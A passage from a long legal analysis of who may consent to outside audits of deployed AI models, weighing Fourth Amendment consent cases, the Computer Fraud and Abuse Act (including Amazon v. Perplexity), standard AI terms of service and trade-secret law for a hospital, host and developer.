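Both sides could use this design in court. The host could argue that the developer never excluded it the way Trulock excluded Conrad by hiding his password. The developer could answer that nobody at the host normally looks inside the model, so the host doesn't have joint access for most purposes, or perhaps for any. The developer's argument is stronger, because White asked how people generally use and access a thing, and a host that would have to write new software to see the model's internals doesn't generally access them.

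The table applies these arguments to the four arrangements. "Yes" means the company either can give permission without relying on shared authority or has a very strong case, and "doubtful" means it would probably lose. No court has decided any of these questions for an AI model.

| Arrangement and who consents | Deployer's records and settings | Answers through the deployer's account | Version the deployer fine-tuned | Internals and weights |
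|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service: deployer | Yes, they are its own | Probably: it uses the account daily and controls who logs in | Probably for questions; no for the altered weights | No, it has never had access |
| Developer's own service: cloud company renting out the machines | No, it only stores them, if it has them at all | No, the account isn't its own | No, for the same reason | No, the developer runs the machines as a tenant would |
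| Model on a cloud host: deployer | Yes, they are its own | Probably, for the same reasons as on the developer's service | Probably for questions; no for weights that the host keeps | No, it has never had access |
| Model on a cloud host: host | No for letters and replies; yes for its own figures on usage | Doubtful: the deployer decides who uses the account | Doubtful: the host only runs it for the deployer | Doubtful: it has custody but little use of its own; no if only the developer has the key |
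| Deployer's premises or isolated network: deployer | Yes, they are its own | Yes, it runs the model itself | Yes for questions; probably for the weights if it can read them | Probably, if it can read the files; no if the developer sealed them |
| Openly released weights: deployer | Yes, they are its own | Yes, it is running its own copy | Yes, it made this version and has the file | Yes, anyone can inspect them |
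| Openly released weights: cloud company renting out the machines | No, it only stores them | No for the deployer's copy; it can run a copy of its own | No, this version belongs to the deployer | Needs nobody's consent for the public weights |

A deployer that runs the model on its own premises is the only party in the table that might be able to show an auditor weights the developer regards as secret. It uses the model every day and, if it can read the files, has fuller access to that copy than the developer does. A licence may still forbid it to show the weights to anyone, but whether that would affect its power to consent under *Matlock* is a separate question.

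### Can a contract take authority away?

Kerr's article considers contracts that give a company more authority. He imagines terms in which users agree that the provider has joint access to and control over their data, and accept the risk that it will consent to a search. He argues that even those terms would not create common authority, because White required people to share a thing in fact. A contract may be evidence of how they share it, but a right to look at the thing is not enough on its own.

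Not everyone agrees. Kerr himself wrote in 2010, before changing his mind, that terms of service might give a provider the power to consent on its users' behalf. The Justice Department's computer crime section, CCIPS, had similarly suggested in older guidance that a notice to users of a private network could establish the administrator's common authority. In *United States v. Young* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit held that FedEx could consent to a search of a parcel because its terms allowed it to inspect what it carried.

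If Kerr is right that a contract can't create common authority, a contract shouldn't be able to remove it either. A clause forbidding outside audits would not undo the authority the hospital gets from using its account every day. A licence clause also wouldn't stop a deployer from showing an evaluator unsealed weights on its own machines. *Frazier* supports this, since the justices ignored a private limit on the cousin's use of the bag. The developer would have to sue for breach of contract.

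The best reply comes from *The Heidi Group, Incorporated versus Texas Health and Human Services Commission* (Oldham, 2025), a Fifth Circuit case about a shared folder. The Heidi Group, a Texas network of anti-abortion clinics and providers, dismissed an employee, Phyllis Morgan, but forgot to cut off her access to its Dropbox files. Over about eleven months she opened the folder 34 times and passed documents to the state agency that had funded the group. According to the group's complaint, a state investigator encouraged her. The court wrote that the group still had a privacy interest in the files even though Morgan could open them. Her employment agreement barred her from opening them after she left, which made her "not an intended confidant, but a prying eavesdropper".

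Here a contract did limit the legal effect of working access. A developer could argue that a host opening the weights for an outsider is in Morgan's position, because it can reach the files but its agreement forbids opening them. That argument is weaker against a deployer using its account as usual. Morgan no longer worked for the group and had no legitimate reason to be in the folder, so Kerr could accept the result without giving the contract independent force. Oldham was also deciding whether the group still had an expectation of privacy, not whether Morgan could consent under *Matlock*. The Fifth Circuit did not have the closer case of a current employee whose contract forbids showing the files to outsiders.

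Contracts probably matter most where they match what the companies do. If the developer and the host have negotiated a clause that limits the host to running the model, and the host keeps to it, the clause is good evidence that the host has custody without mutual use. Kerr's argument rests in part on the fact that hardly anyone reads terms of service. In one experiment he describes, most people who joined a fake social network accepted a clause signing over their first-born child. This matters little between a developer and a cloud company, because both have lawyers who read the contract. It matters more for standard terms that a hospital accepted with a click, though a hospital is better placed to read them than an individual user is.

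Even a contract that promises access may not permit every way of getting it. The Heidi Group had promised Texas "unrestricted access" to its records. Oldham read this as a promise to produce records when the state asked, and thought it would be absurd to let officials break into the office at night or secretly enter the online folder. Likewise, a developer that agrees to audits on request has not agreed to let an evaluator secretly get access through the host.

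### What an auditor can claim not to know

An evaluator who is wrong about authority to consent may still be able to rely on apparent authority, the rule from *Rodriguez* that excuses a reasonable mistake about the facts. Published terms make such a mistake harder to claim. Anthropic's terms on AWS's website take only a few minutes to read, and they forbid customers to reverse engineer or duplicate the service or to support anyone else who tries. A reasonably cautious government evaluator of AI models wouldn't ignore terms like these, even if most people might.

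Reading a restriction matters only if the evaluator learns something from it about who controls what. If Kerr is right, a clause against audits doesn't remove the hospital's authority over its account, so an evaluator who has read the clause can still reasonably believe that the hospital may consent. For the weights, the difficulty exists even without published terms, because the evaluator already knows that the host is running another company's model, just as the officers in *Stoner* knew that they were talking to a hotel clerk. Believing that hosts may legally open whatever they store is a mistake about the law, which *Rodriguez* doesn't excuse.

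Some mistakes by an evaluator would be reasonable. The host might wrongly say that the developer had agreed to the inspection, and produce a convincing letter. The hospital might say that it runs an openly released model when its technical staff had installed a licensed one. In a 2006 Sixth Circuit case, a wife told police that she and her husband used the family computer without separate passwords. The judges let the police rely on her statement, even though she hadn't mentioned that she mostly used another computer. An evaluator might also check the right page of terms but misjudge which version applied to the hospital that week, since Anthropic can generally revise its terms on 30 days' notice.

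When a hospital refers to "our model", it may mean one that it trained, one that it fine-tuned or one that it rents, just as Gail Fischer's "our" apartment could have meant one where she used to live. The evaluator should therefore ask who made the original and who can read the files. It also shouldn't tell the hospital to leave the licence out of the papers it sends. After *Buckner*, deliberately not reading the licence would raise the same suspicion as officers deliberately trying not to notice a password.

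## Can the developer stop the audit by refusing?

Scott Randolph refused in person, to the officer who wanted to search his house. In the hospital example the developer has also refused, but nobody from the company was there. Suppose the hospital has common authority over its account and a government evaluator has taken over the audit, so whether the consent is valid is a legal question. Whether the developer's refusal overrides the hospital's permission then depends mainly on whether a company can be present without sending anyone. No court seems to have decided that, so any answer has to be inferred from cases about people and their homes.

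### Where is the door?

In *Fernandez*, the Supreme Court required the objector to be on the premises that police want to search. A developer rarely has staff at the hospital or in the host's data centre, so the rule, read literally, would exclude almost every developer.

In the closest real case, the court also ruled against the person who objected from elsewhere. In 2002, officers searching Roy Hudspeth's business under a warrant found child abuse images on his work computer. A corporal asked to search his home computer. Hudspeth refused, and police took him to jail. The corporal then went to the house and asked Hudspeth's wife for the computer, without mentioning the refusal. When she asked what would happen if she said no, he told her he would apply for a warrant and leave an armed officer in the house in the meantime. She tried to phone her lawyer, couldn't reach him, and agreed.

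In *United States of America v. Roy J. Hudspeth* (Riley, 2008), the full Eighth Circuit upheld the seizure, with Judge Melloy and two colleagues dissenting. Hudspeth had clearly refused the same officer access to the same computer, but he was not at the door. A developer that refuses by phone or email is in much the same position.

A more generous court might ask why presence mattered. Souter wanted a rule that police could apply without hunting for objectors, so he protected the objector who takes part in the "threshold colloquy", the conversation in which police get permission. If the developer's lawyer joins the video call on which the hospital hands over a login, the evaluator hears the refusal and knows that it is current. That serves Souter's purpose better than Alito's, because Alito also relied on what a visitor risks by pushing past someone in a doorway, "at best an uncomfortable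 scene and at worst violence", and a video call can be uncomfortable but not violent.

### A developer that doesn't know

If the developer never hears of the audit, the hospital's consent is enough. In *Randolph*, the Supreme Court did not protect people who were nearby but unaware of the search, such as Edward Rodriguez, who was asleep. A developer whose model runs on Amazon Bedrock often won't know about an audit either, because it can't see customers' traffic there.

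Under these cases, the evaluator has no duty to tell the developer about the audit. But Souter's reasons for that rule don't fit an audit well. Officers at a door may not know who else lives in the house, while an evaluator knows who made the model and can email them. Even police sometimes contact the other person. In *Andrus*, according to the Tenth Circuit, investigators who already had the father's consent phoned Ray Andrus at work and paused the search of his computer until, by their account, he agreed to it too. And while many suspects agree when asked, a developer that has already refused once is unlikely to.

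Riley added that the corporal didn't have to tell Mrs Hudspeth what her husband had said. By that reasoning, an evaluator whom the developer had refused could ask the host for access without mentioning the refusal. The host would surely want to know about it, since it has its own contract with the developer.

However, an evaluator may not remove an objector to prevent an objection. Suppose the developer normally receives an alert when an outsider logs in, and the evaluator persuades the host to switch the alerts off for an afternoon. That looks like removing a resident from the doorway so that he can't refuse a search. A court would ask, as in *Fernandez*, whether there was an objectively good reason for switching them off, such as a court order.

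Choosing a route on which the developer never gets alerts is different. Kerr observed in SCOTUSblog's *Five thoughts on Fernandez v. California* (2014) that police can now get around *Randolph* fairly easily by asking for consent while the target is out. An evaluator that tests through Bedrock instead of the developer's own service does something similar, and these cases would probably allow it.

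### Standard terms and letters

The developer's standard terms may forbid customers to let outsiders test the model. An evaluator can read those terms in advance, whereas a visitor can't know a household's unusual rules. But knowing a rule is different from hearing someone object. The developer wrote the terms for every customer, long before this evaluator asked for anything, so they closely resemble Alito's sign in front of the house.

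*Fourth Amendment* (2014), a Harvard Law Review comment on *Fernandez*, lists how to object among the questions courts would face if an objector didn't have to be present. Standard terms probably fail as a refusal, and they would raise further questions. A court would have to decide whether they bind an evaluator who never accepted them, and whether a ban on "testing" covers a doctor who sends the same letter twice to see if the mark changes.

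A letter that names the hospital, the evaluator and the model is much clearer, but *Fernandez* still makes it hard to rely on. Walter Fernandez told the police at his own door that he objected, and an hour later his objection no longer counted. It would be odd if a company's letter carried more weight than an objection made in person.

The developer's best reply is that Alito's practical worries hardly arise here, because the letter could apply to one evaluator and expire with the hospital's licence. Nobody would have to ask, as Alito did, whether an objector who had stopped paying rent still shared the home. Alito also doubted that a relative, a neighbour or someone from a group that helps abused women would think Rojas lacked the authority to invite them in while Fernandez was in jail. Companies may expect the opposite. If the hospital invites a consultant to test a supplier's software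 and the supplier then sends the consultant a letter forbidding it, the consultant will probably stop and call a lawyer.

That is a respectable argument, and it starts from social expectations, as Souter did. But Alito limited the rule to objectors who are present so that courts wouldn't have to examine each objection in this way, and a lower court would have little room to make an exception. A letter can have far more effect under other law. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a written refusal helped make later access unlawful under the federal hacking statute.

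### A refusal halfway through

The developer may find out about the audit only after the evaluator has run 2,000 of its 5,000 patient records. In *Williams v. People* (Samour, 2019), the Colorado Supreme Court held that an objector must be on or near the premises and must object when police receive the other occupant's consent. Kirk Williams, the husband, objected too late because officers were already inside his home. Samour worried that if late objections counted, courts would have to decide what happened to evidence already collected, and officers might search carelessly because someone could stop them at any moment.

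By the same reasoning, the evaluator could finish its 5,000 records. If it then wanted the host to save the model's internal values, it would need new permission, and the developer would still have time to object.

An early agreement between the hospital and the evaluator wouldn't necessarily prevent the developer from objecting either. Mrs Williams had first consented at her church, before the officers went to the house, but Samour wrote that her husband's refusal at the door would still have counted. If the hospital signs in January and the evaluator doesn't log in until March, the developer can probably object until March, provided a court accepts that it can be present at all.

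### A developer that must approve each session

The developer most resembles the occupant who objected at the door in Randolph when each outside session needs its approval. Suppose the developer holds the decryption key. Its system releases the key automatically for the hospital's ordinary sessions, but an employee must approve any session for an outsider. If the evaluator requests a session and the employee refuses, the refusal is express, reaches the evaluator directly, and comes at the moment of entry. Nobody needs to work out how long the refusal lasts, because the developer can refuse again next time.

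*Randolph* would still be hard to apply in some cases. It protects only someone who expressly refuses, so a developer who doesn't answer a request hasn't objected, even though the model stays locked. A system that automatically rejects every outsider is more like a lock than a person objecting. If the connection drops, it may also be unclear whether the developer is still present. Jeffrey Fisher, who represented Fernandez, raised a similar question in ABA Journal's *High court tackles another 4th Amendment case*, asking whether an objector who leaves to take a phone call is still present.

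In a SCOTUSblog post, Kerr imagined police who hear a refusal, wait five minutes and ring the bell again while the objector is in the bathroom. If the developer refused at nine o'clock, the evaluator could try the same thing five minutes later by asking the hospital to open an ordinary session and let the evaluator type. Kerr suggested that an objection made at the door might last as long as the objector stays on the premises. On that view, the developer's refusal would still count while its staff were on duty.

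Objecting in person may not be enough, however. Richard King did so, and Hardiman gave his refusal no effect because a computer isn't a home. Withholding the key protects the developer's weights better than refusing consent, because a hospital or host that can't open a file has no access to share.

Even a valid refusal would protect only the developer, just as the ruling in *Randolph* covered only Scott. A regulator might still be able to use the results against the hospital, which had agreed to the audit and whose instructions may have caused the problem.

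### Does a licence put the developer in charge?

Souter's rule that neither occupant can overrule the other has an exception for hierarchies such as parent and child. A developer might claim that its licence creates a similar hierarchy, since the developer sets the terms and can usually end the arrangement.

Souter meant hierarchies that any visitor would recognise. A contract between two businesses gives each of them duties, but it doesn't rank one above the other. Landlords also set terms and can end a lease, but that doesn't give them authority to admit police. In the storage-unit case, paying the rent didn't put Roper above Murphy.

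If a licence did create a hierarchy, the developer would presumably have more authority over the model than the hospital and might be able to stop the audit. But a parent can also admit visitors over a child's objection, so the developer could likewise let an evaluator into the hospital's account against the hospital's wishes, and the evaluator would see patients' letters. No hospital would accept a licence on those terms. It makes more sense to treat the hospital and the developer as equals over the account they share, with the hospital controlling its records and the developer controlling its weights.

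### When patients are in danger

Under *Randolph*, police may still enter over an objection to protect someone. Suppose the model has begun marking letters about stroke symptoms as routine, and two patients have died. The hospital can protect its own patients at once, without an evaluator, by going back to reading letters by hand. But other hospitals may be using the same version. To warn them, the evaluator has to know whether the fault is in the model or in this hospital's instructions, and a day of tests through the hospital's account might show which.

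Souter would let police in if they had good reason to believe that violence "has just occurred or is about to (or soon will) occur". Roberts complained that this was looser than the usual emergency exception and amounted to consent plus a good reason. A looser standard would help the evaluator, because the danger to patients would be spread over days. Extending the exception from domestic violence to a faulty model is a considerable step, though in both cases people may be hurt while officials wait.

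A late objection would matter even less in such a case. Hall, a criminal defence lawyer, reports a decision in which one occupant let an officer into a home to investigate her report of domestic violence. The other occupant, Coleman, objected only afterwards, and the court held that the objection didn't invalidate the entry.

The emergency would also limit the audit. The evaluator could test letters about strokes, but the deaths wouldn't justify studying the whole model. If the replies also showed ethnic bias, the evaluator could probably use them, just as police may seize evidence in plain view.

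A routine yearly audit has no such justification, because the evaluator is only gathering evidence and has time to ask a judge. The hospital's original complaint is harder to classify. If patients from one group wait longer, some may come to harm every week. But the delays have continued for a while and another few days would probably change little, so a court would likely treat an audit of that complaint as a search for evidence too.

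The developer's objection could itself create some urgency, since a company that knows what the evaluator wants can replace the model with a new version. Judge Fuentes would have upheld the seizure of King's hard drive for a similar reason. But preserving the model without opening it would usually be enough. In Riley, the Court relied on a rule that lets police secure a home while they apply for a warrant. A host could likewise keep a copy of the current version until a judge decides.

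### What the hospital can still hand over

After a refusal, the hospital can still give the evaluator its own logs and patient records, subject to its duties to patients, and its doctors can describe what they noticed. In Randolph, Souter expressly left these options open to an occupant who wants to help the police, and the information might be enough for a warrant.

The hospital might also run the paired letters itself and pass on the results. *Williams* offers some support for this. Mrs Williams fetched the hidden drugs from the garage herself and gave them to an officer, and a majority of Colorado's court of appeals thought this was not a Fourth Amendment search because she had acted on her own initiative. One judge on that court doubted the reasoning, and Samour left the point undecided. The hospital would be safest if it designed and ran the test before calling the evaluator. If the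 evaluator wrote the letters and told the hospital when to send them, the developer could argue that the hospital was acting for the government.

### How the judges would probably decide

The judges' opinions allow some guesses about a routine audit in which the hospital lets the evaluator send letters through its account but the developer has refused in writing.

Under Souter's majority opinion in Randolph, the audit could probably go ahead, because the developer took no part in the conversation in which the hospital gave permission. The case would be harder if the developer's lawyer had joined that conversation and refused. Neither company outranks the other, and the special protection of the home, which favored the objecting occupant in Randolph, would not apply. If a court treated the disputed permission as no permission, that would be a serious obstacle to examining the weights but a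 minor one to sending the model questions, which may not be a search.

Breyer would weigh all the circumstances together. Most of those he stressed in *Randolph* would favour the developer, because the evaluator wants only evidence and has time to get a warrant. But nobody objected in person, his concern was with police entering a home, and he later joined Alito's opinion in *Fernandez*. He would probably allow the routine audit, and almost certainly the urgent one.

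Under Roberts's reasoning in his Randolph dissent, the developer clearly could not stop the hospital from letting an auditor use the model. By selling the hospital access, the developer accepted the risk that the hospital would let someone else use the model, even over the developer's objection. But the hospital's consent would not cover anything the developer had kept locked away, just as one occupant's consent to a search would not cover another's locked suitcase under the bed.

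The *Fernandez* majority would give the letter no effect because the developer was absent. A SCOTUSblog report on the decision described an "apparent antipathy" toward *Randolph* among those justices other than Breyer, so they would be unlikely to extend it to a company. Alito's concern for Rojas's independence might also favour a hospital that distrusts its supplier, although a hospital with lawyers needs far less protection than a woman whose partner has beaten her.

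Hardiman would find this case easiest. A model isn't a dwelling, so in his view the developer couldn't stop the audit even by objecting in person. Fuentes didn't want to deny people a say over belongings they share, so he might side with the developer if its lawyer had objected on the call, unless the developer was about to replace the model.

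## What do hacking, contract and trade-secret law say?

A developer has to rely on the law that applies between companies to stop an audit by the hospital's private auditor. Under that law, a written refusal can have far more force than under *Fernandez*.

### When is access "without authorization"?

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to punish hackers. The act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue, but they must show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

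The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his patrol-car computer to look up a license plate for an acquaintance who paid him about $5,000. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Justice Barrett called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", SCOTUSblog reports. The test is whether a person can enter a computer system, or a particular area within it. Someone entitled to open a file does not commit this crime by opening it for a bad reason. The government had wanted the reason to count, which, the Congressional Research Service explains, would have made criminal liability depend on websites' terms of service and other private rules.

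In a footnote that Lawfare reproduces, Barrett left open whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" can too. A doctor at the hospital who sends the model an invented letter is probably safe either way, because the hospital's account is open to her. The weights are behind a closed gate on either reading. The case of an outsider who borrows the hospital's login is less clear, because the developer can argue that it opened the gate only for the hospital.

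### The shotgun and the safe-deposit box

The closest precedent for a borrowed login is the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first hundred people who each brought in a hundred friends. When a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power's software created an event, photo or status on that person's Facebook profile. Facebook's system sent more than 60,000 promotional emails as a result.

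Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter the day it learned of the campaign, then blocked Power's IP address. Power switched addresses and carried on for several weeks.

Judge Graber reasoned that, before the letter arrived, Power could reasonably have thought the users' permission was enough. She compared a user's click to letting a friend use one's computer or log in to one's email. After the letter, Power knew that Facebook had withdrawn permission, and its continued access violated the act.

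To explain why the users' consent was no longer enough, Graber imagined someone who wants to borrow jewellery from a friend's safe-deposit box. The friend agrees and lends him the key. He goes to the bank carrying a shotgun, and the bank throws him out and bans him. To go back, he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's, because the friend controls the box but the bank controls the building. In the same way, Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own data and pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

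Graber's rule doesn't depend on the bank having a good reason to refuse, though the shotgun in her example gives it an obvious one. Facebook did not have to prove that Power was dangerous, and a developer would not have to prove that an auditor was. The objector also doesn't have to be present, unlike in *Randolph*. A letter is enough, and the objection remains in effect after the day it is sent.

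Graber also set limits that help auditors. Breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the act. Getting around a blocked address does not by itself violate it either, because the person may not realise that the block was meant for them. She did not decide what happens when standard terms say that any breach automatically ends permission. A developer that has only published a rule against outside testing is therefore in a much weaker position than one that has written to the auditor by name.

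Facebook easily met the loss requirement in that case, because its staff had spent more than $5,000 worth of time investigating and responding. In *Van Buren*, Barrett later described loss under the act as mainly technological harm, such as corrupted files. A developer could probably count the hours its engineers spent tracing an auditor's login as loss, but not the customers it lost when the auditor published. Graber threw out an earlier award of more than $3 million, and the trial judge eventually ordered Power to pay $79,640.50. Power's chief executive was personally liable, which might worry the head of a small auditing firm more than the amount.

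### Amazon v. Perplexity

Ten years later the same court considered software that runs on a user's own computer and acts for the user. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on request. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not allow such products in its store. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading Amazon’s identification of the Comet AI agent" and putting customers' data at risk. Amazon sued in November 2025.

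On 9 March 2026, Judge Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a case is decided. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* reports that the order required Perplexity to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems, stop creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, and destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal.

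On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Judge Smith's reasoning depends on how the Assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers reply with instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. Only the browser, which runs on the user's computer, communicates with Amazon.

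Smith concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or company, and he considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced, and the user the one accessing the computers. He also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that he thought Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. Amazon's claim under California's similar statute failed for the same reason, even though that statute defines access more broadly.

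Smith wrote that *Power Ventures* did not control the result because its author had focused on authorisation and hardly discussed access. This distinction is weak, since Power could not have been liable without accessing Facebook. A more convincing distinction is that Power's own systems had acted directly on Facebook's site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but noted that it did not overturn *Power Ventures*.

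Smith ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence so far, and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. According to Cooley, the answer might change if the agent were more autonomous or if the AI company's servers contacted the website directly. Smith added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). It argued that the ruling weakened website owners' control over how "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Eleven days later, Amazon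 filed an amended complaint in which it relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If the evidence showed that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's directly, the reasoning in the August ruling would no longer protect Perplexity.

### Who should press the button?

These two cases suggest that an auditor should think carefully about whose computer sends the test letters.

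Suppose the hospital creates a login for the auditor, and the auditor sends its 5,000 records from its own office. The auditor is accessing the model, as Power accessed Facebook. The hospital's permission is probably enough at first. If the developer objects by letter after 2,000 records, the auditor should stop, but it can keep the results it already has. The Colorado court in *Williams* let officers continue after a late objection, but a private auditor has no such allowance under *Power Ventures*.

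Suppose the auditor writes a testing program and the hospital runs it on its own computers, through its own account. The hospital sends the records, receives the replies and passes them to the auditor. Under Smith's reasoning, the hospital is the one accessing the model, with permission. The auditor's position is even better than Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers sent instructions throughout.

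The developer's best answer is Graber's statement in *Power Ventures* that once someone has lost permission, "the enlisting of a third party to aid in access" doesn't excuse them. An auditor that was refused access and then looked for a hospital with an account would have reason to worry about this. A hospital that wanted the audit from the start, and hired the auditor to design it, is much more like Comet's shoppers. The developer could still write to the hospital and withdraw its access altogether. Neither arrangement would then be legally safe, but the developer would lose a customer.

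Someone other than the developer may own the computers. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS is the bank in Graber's example. A letter from the developer alone might then not withdraw permission, and the developer would have to persuade AWS to send one. The developer could perhaps still sue, since the Ninth Circuit held in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) that people other than a computer's owner can do so. But it would have to show that the access was unauthorised, and AWS's permission would be strong evidence that it was authorised. If the hospital runs the model on its own premises, the hospital is both the bank and the friend with the key, so the act would hardly restrict an auditor whom it let in.

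No court has applied either case to an AI audit, and the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in nine western states. The EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity's view of the technology, says it often advises programmers about this act even when they only build tools for others to use. A careful auditor would still prefer that the hospital run the tests itself.

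### What the standard terms forbid

Contract law gives developers better grounds to object to an audit, because the hospital has agreed to terms set by the developer or another company. But the usual restrictions are narrower than a ban on audits.

Ordinary testing is generally allowed. AWS has let customers benchmark its services on the condition that it may benchmark their products, and Google Cloud has used similar terms. Neither OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 nor Anthropic's August 2025 terms for Bedrock customers contain a general ban on testing. A hospital that sends matched letters to check its own system is doing what a sensible customer would do before relying on any software.

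All these companies restrict reverse engineering. Anthropic also bans helping anyone else try. OpenAI's 2023 terms also prohibited "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover the underlying components of its systems. Google's terms for its Gemini models have specifically mentioned model weights. AWS's customer agreement has forbidden attempts to derive the source code of its services.

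Matched letters probably don't count as reverse engineering, because they show what a model does rather than how the developer built it. But the internal values in the worked audit could reveal weights, so a developer could easily call the request for them reverse engineering.

OpenAI's 2023 terms forbade customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys, the codes that let a program use an account. A hospital that emailed its key to an auditor would probably have broken that rule, while one that ran the auditor's program itself would not. Anthropic's terms let customers build products for their own users, so they are more likely to allow a hospital to give the auditor a separate login, but they forbid resale without approval. Companies revise these terms often, so a hospital has to check the version in its own contract.

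The terms most restrict auditors who look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's terms for individual users have forbidden bypassing its "safety mitigations", which testers do to check whether those mitigations work.

### Would a court enforce them?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that many of these terms would survive in court. They found no developer that had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or an injunction, although some had suspended accounts.

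Henderson and Lemley think that model weights and outputs are largely uncopyrightable, because weights may be purely functional and nobody wrote the outputs in the sense copyright law requires. A licence normally permits something the owner could otherwise prevent, so a developer may have nothing to license. It could still argue that the customer made a promise, but federal copyright law sometimes overrides state contract law. If Congress left something free to copy, a company may not be able to use standard terms to recreate copyright protection for it. Courts in different parts of the country disagree about how far federal law overrides such terms.

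The argument is strongest against clauses that restrict what people do with outputs, such as a ban on using them to train a competing model, and weaker against rules about who may use an account. The hospital pays for computing time on someone else's machines, and the seller can usually decide whom to serve, whether or not anyone owns the outputs. A court could refuse to enforce a clause about outputs and still hold the hospital to its promise not to share a key.

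Recent cases also suggest that contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. In LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, the Ninth Circuit held that this collection was not access without authorisation. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the case ended in an agreed judgment against hiQ with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

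A clause that tried to silence an auditor might be even harder to enforce. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, an antivirus software maker, from using a clause that told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its approval. The judge found the wording deceptive. Henderson and Lemley object that some AI terms discourage good-faith research, and would prefer that legislators decide which uses of AI are harmful enough to forbid.

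Even if the terms are valid, they may not bind the auditor. Facebook and Power had no contract, as Graber pointed out, and an auditor that never opened an account may have none with the developer. The developer could sue the hospital for breach, but it would have to try a different claim against the auditor, such as interference with a contract, and prove that the auditor knowingly caused the breach.

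### What a breach would cost the hospital

American courts award contract damages to make up for a loss, not to punish. Five thousand test letters cost the developer almost nothing, and the hospital has paid for them. The developer would lose more if other hospitals later read that the model was biased and cancelled.

That loss would be hard to recover if the report was true. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), television reporters used false job applications to get hired at a supermarket chain and secretly filmed how it handled food. The Fourth Circuit held that the chain could not recover for damage caused by the broadcast without meeting the requirements of a defamation claim, and Food Lion ended up with two dollars in damages. The hospital would be at more risk if it had signed a promise of secrecy, since the Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that a source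 could sue newspapers for breaking their promise not to name him.

The developer can close the account, which is cheaper than suing and doesn't require asking a court whether its terms are valid. If the hospital receives 4,000 letters a week and a member of staff takes three minutes to read and mark each one, losing the model would create 200 hours of work a week, enough for five full-time staff whom the hospital no longer employs. Bedrock offers other developers' models, but the hospital would have to rewrite its instructions and check the replacement before trusting it with patients.

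Amazon responded to Meta's AI assistant, Muse, in much the same way. Constantin reports that Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product, and Amazon then blocked Muse. Customers saw a message saying that the agent's continued access broke terms they had agreed to.

### When is a test result a trade secret?

Trade-secret law matters most for white-box audits. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily discover it. The weights of a closed model fit this definition well, even if nobody can copyright them, but openly released weights don't because they are public.

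An audit result is a much weaker candidate for trade-secret protection. Any customer could have discovered the gap reported in the worked audit by sending the same records, and the developer may not have known about it. Under Anthropic's Bedrock terms, the customer owns the replies, so it is also hard to claim that a table counting them is Anthropic's secret.

A company breaks the statute if it obtains a trade secret by improper means, or if it discloses or uses one that it knows was obtained that way or came from someone who had a duty to protect it. Improper means include theft, bribery and breaking a duty of secrecy. The statute expressly excludes reverse engineering, so buying a product and working out how it functions is not improper. A contract can still forbid reverse engineering. It is less clear whether breaking such a contract makes the reverse engineering improper under the statute,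 and an auditor would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

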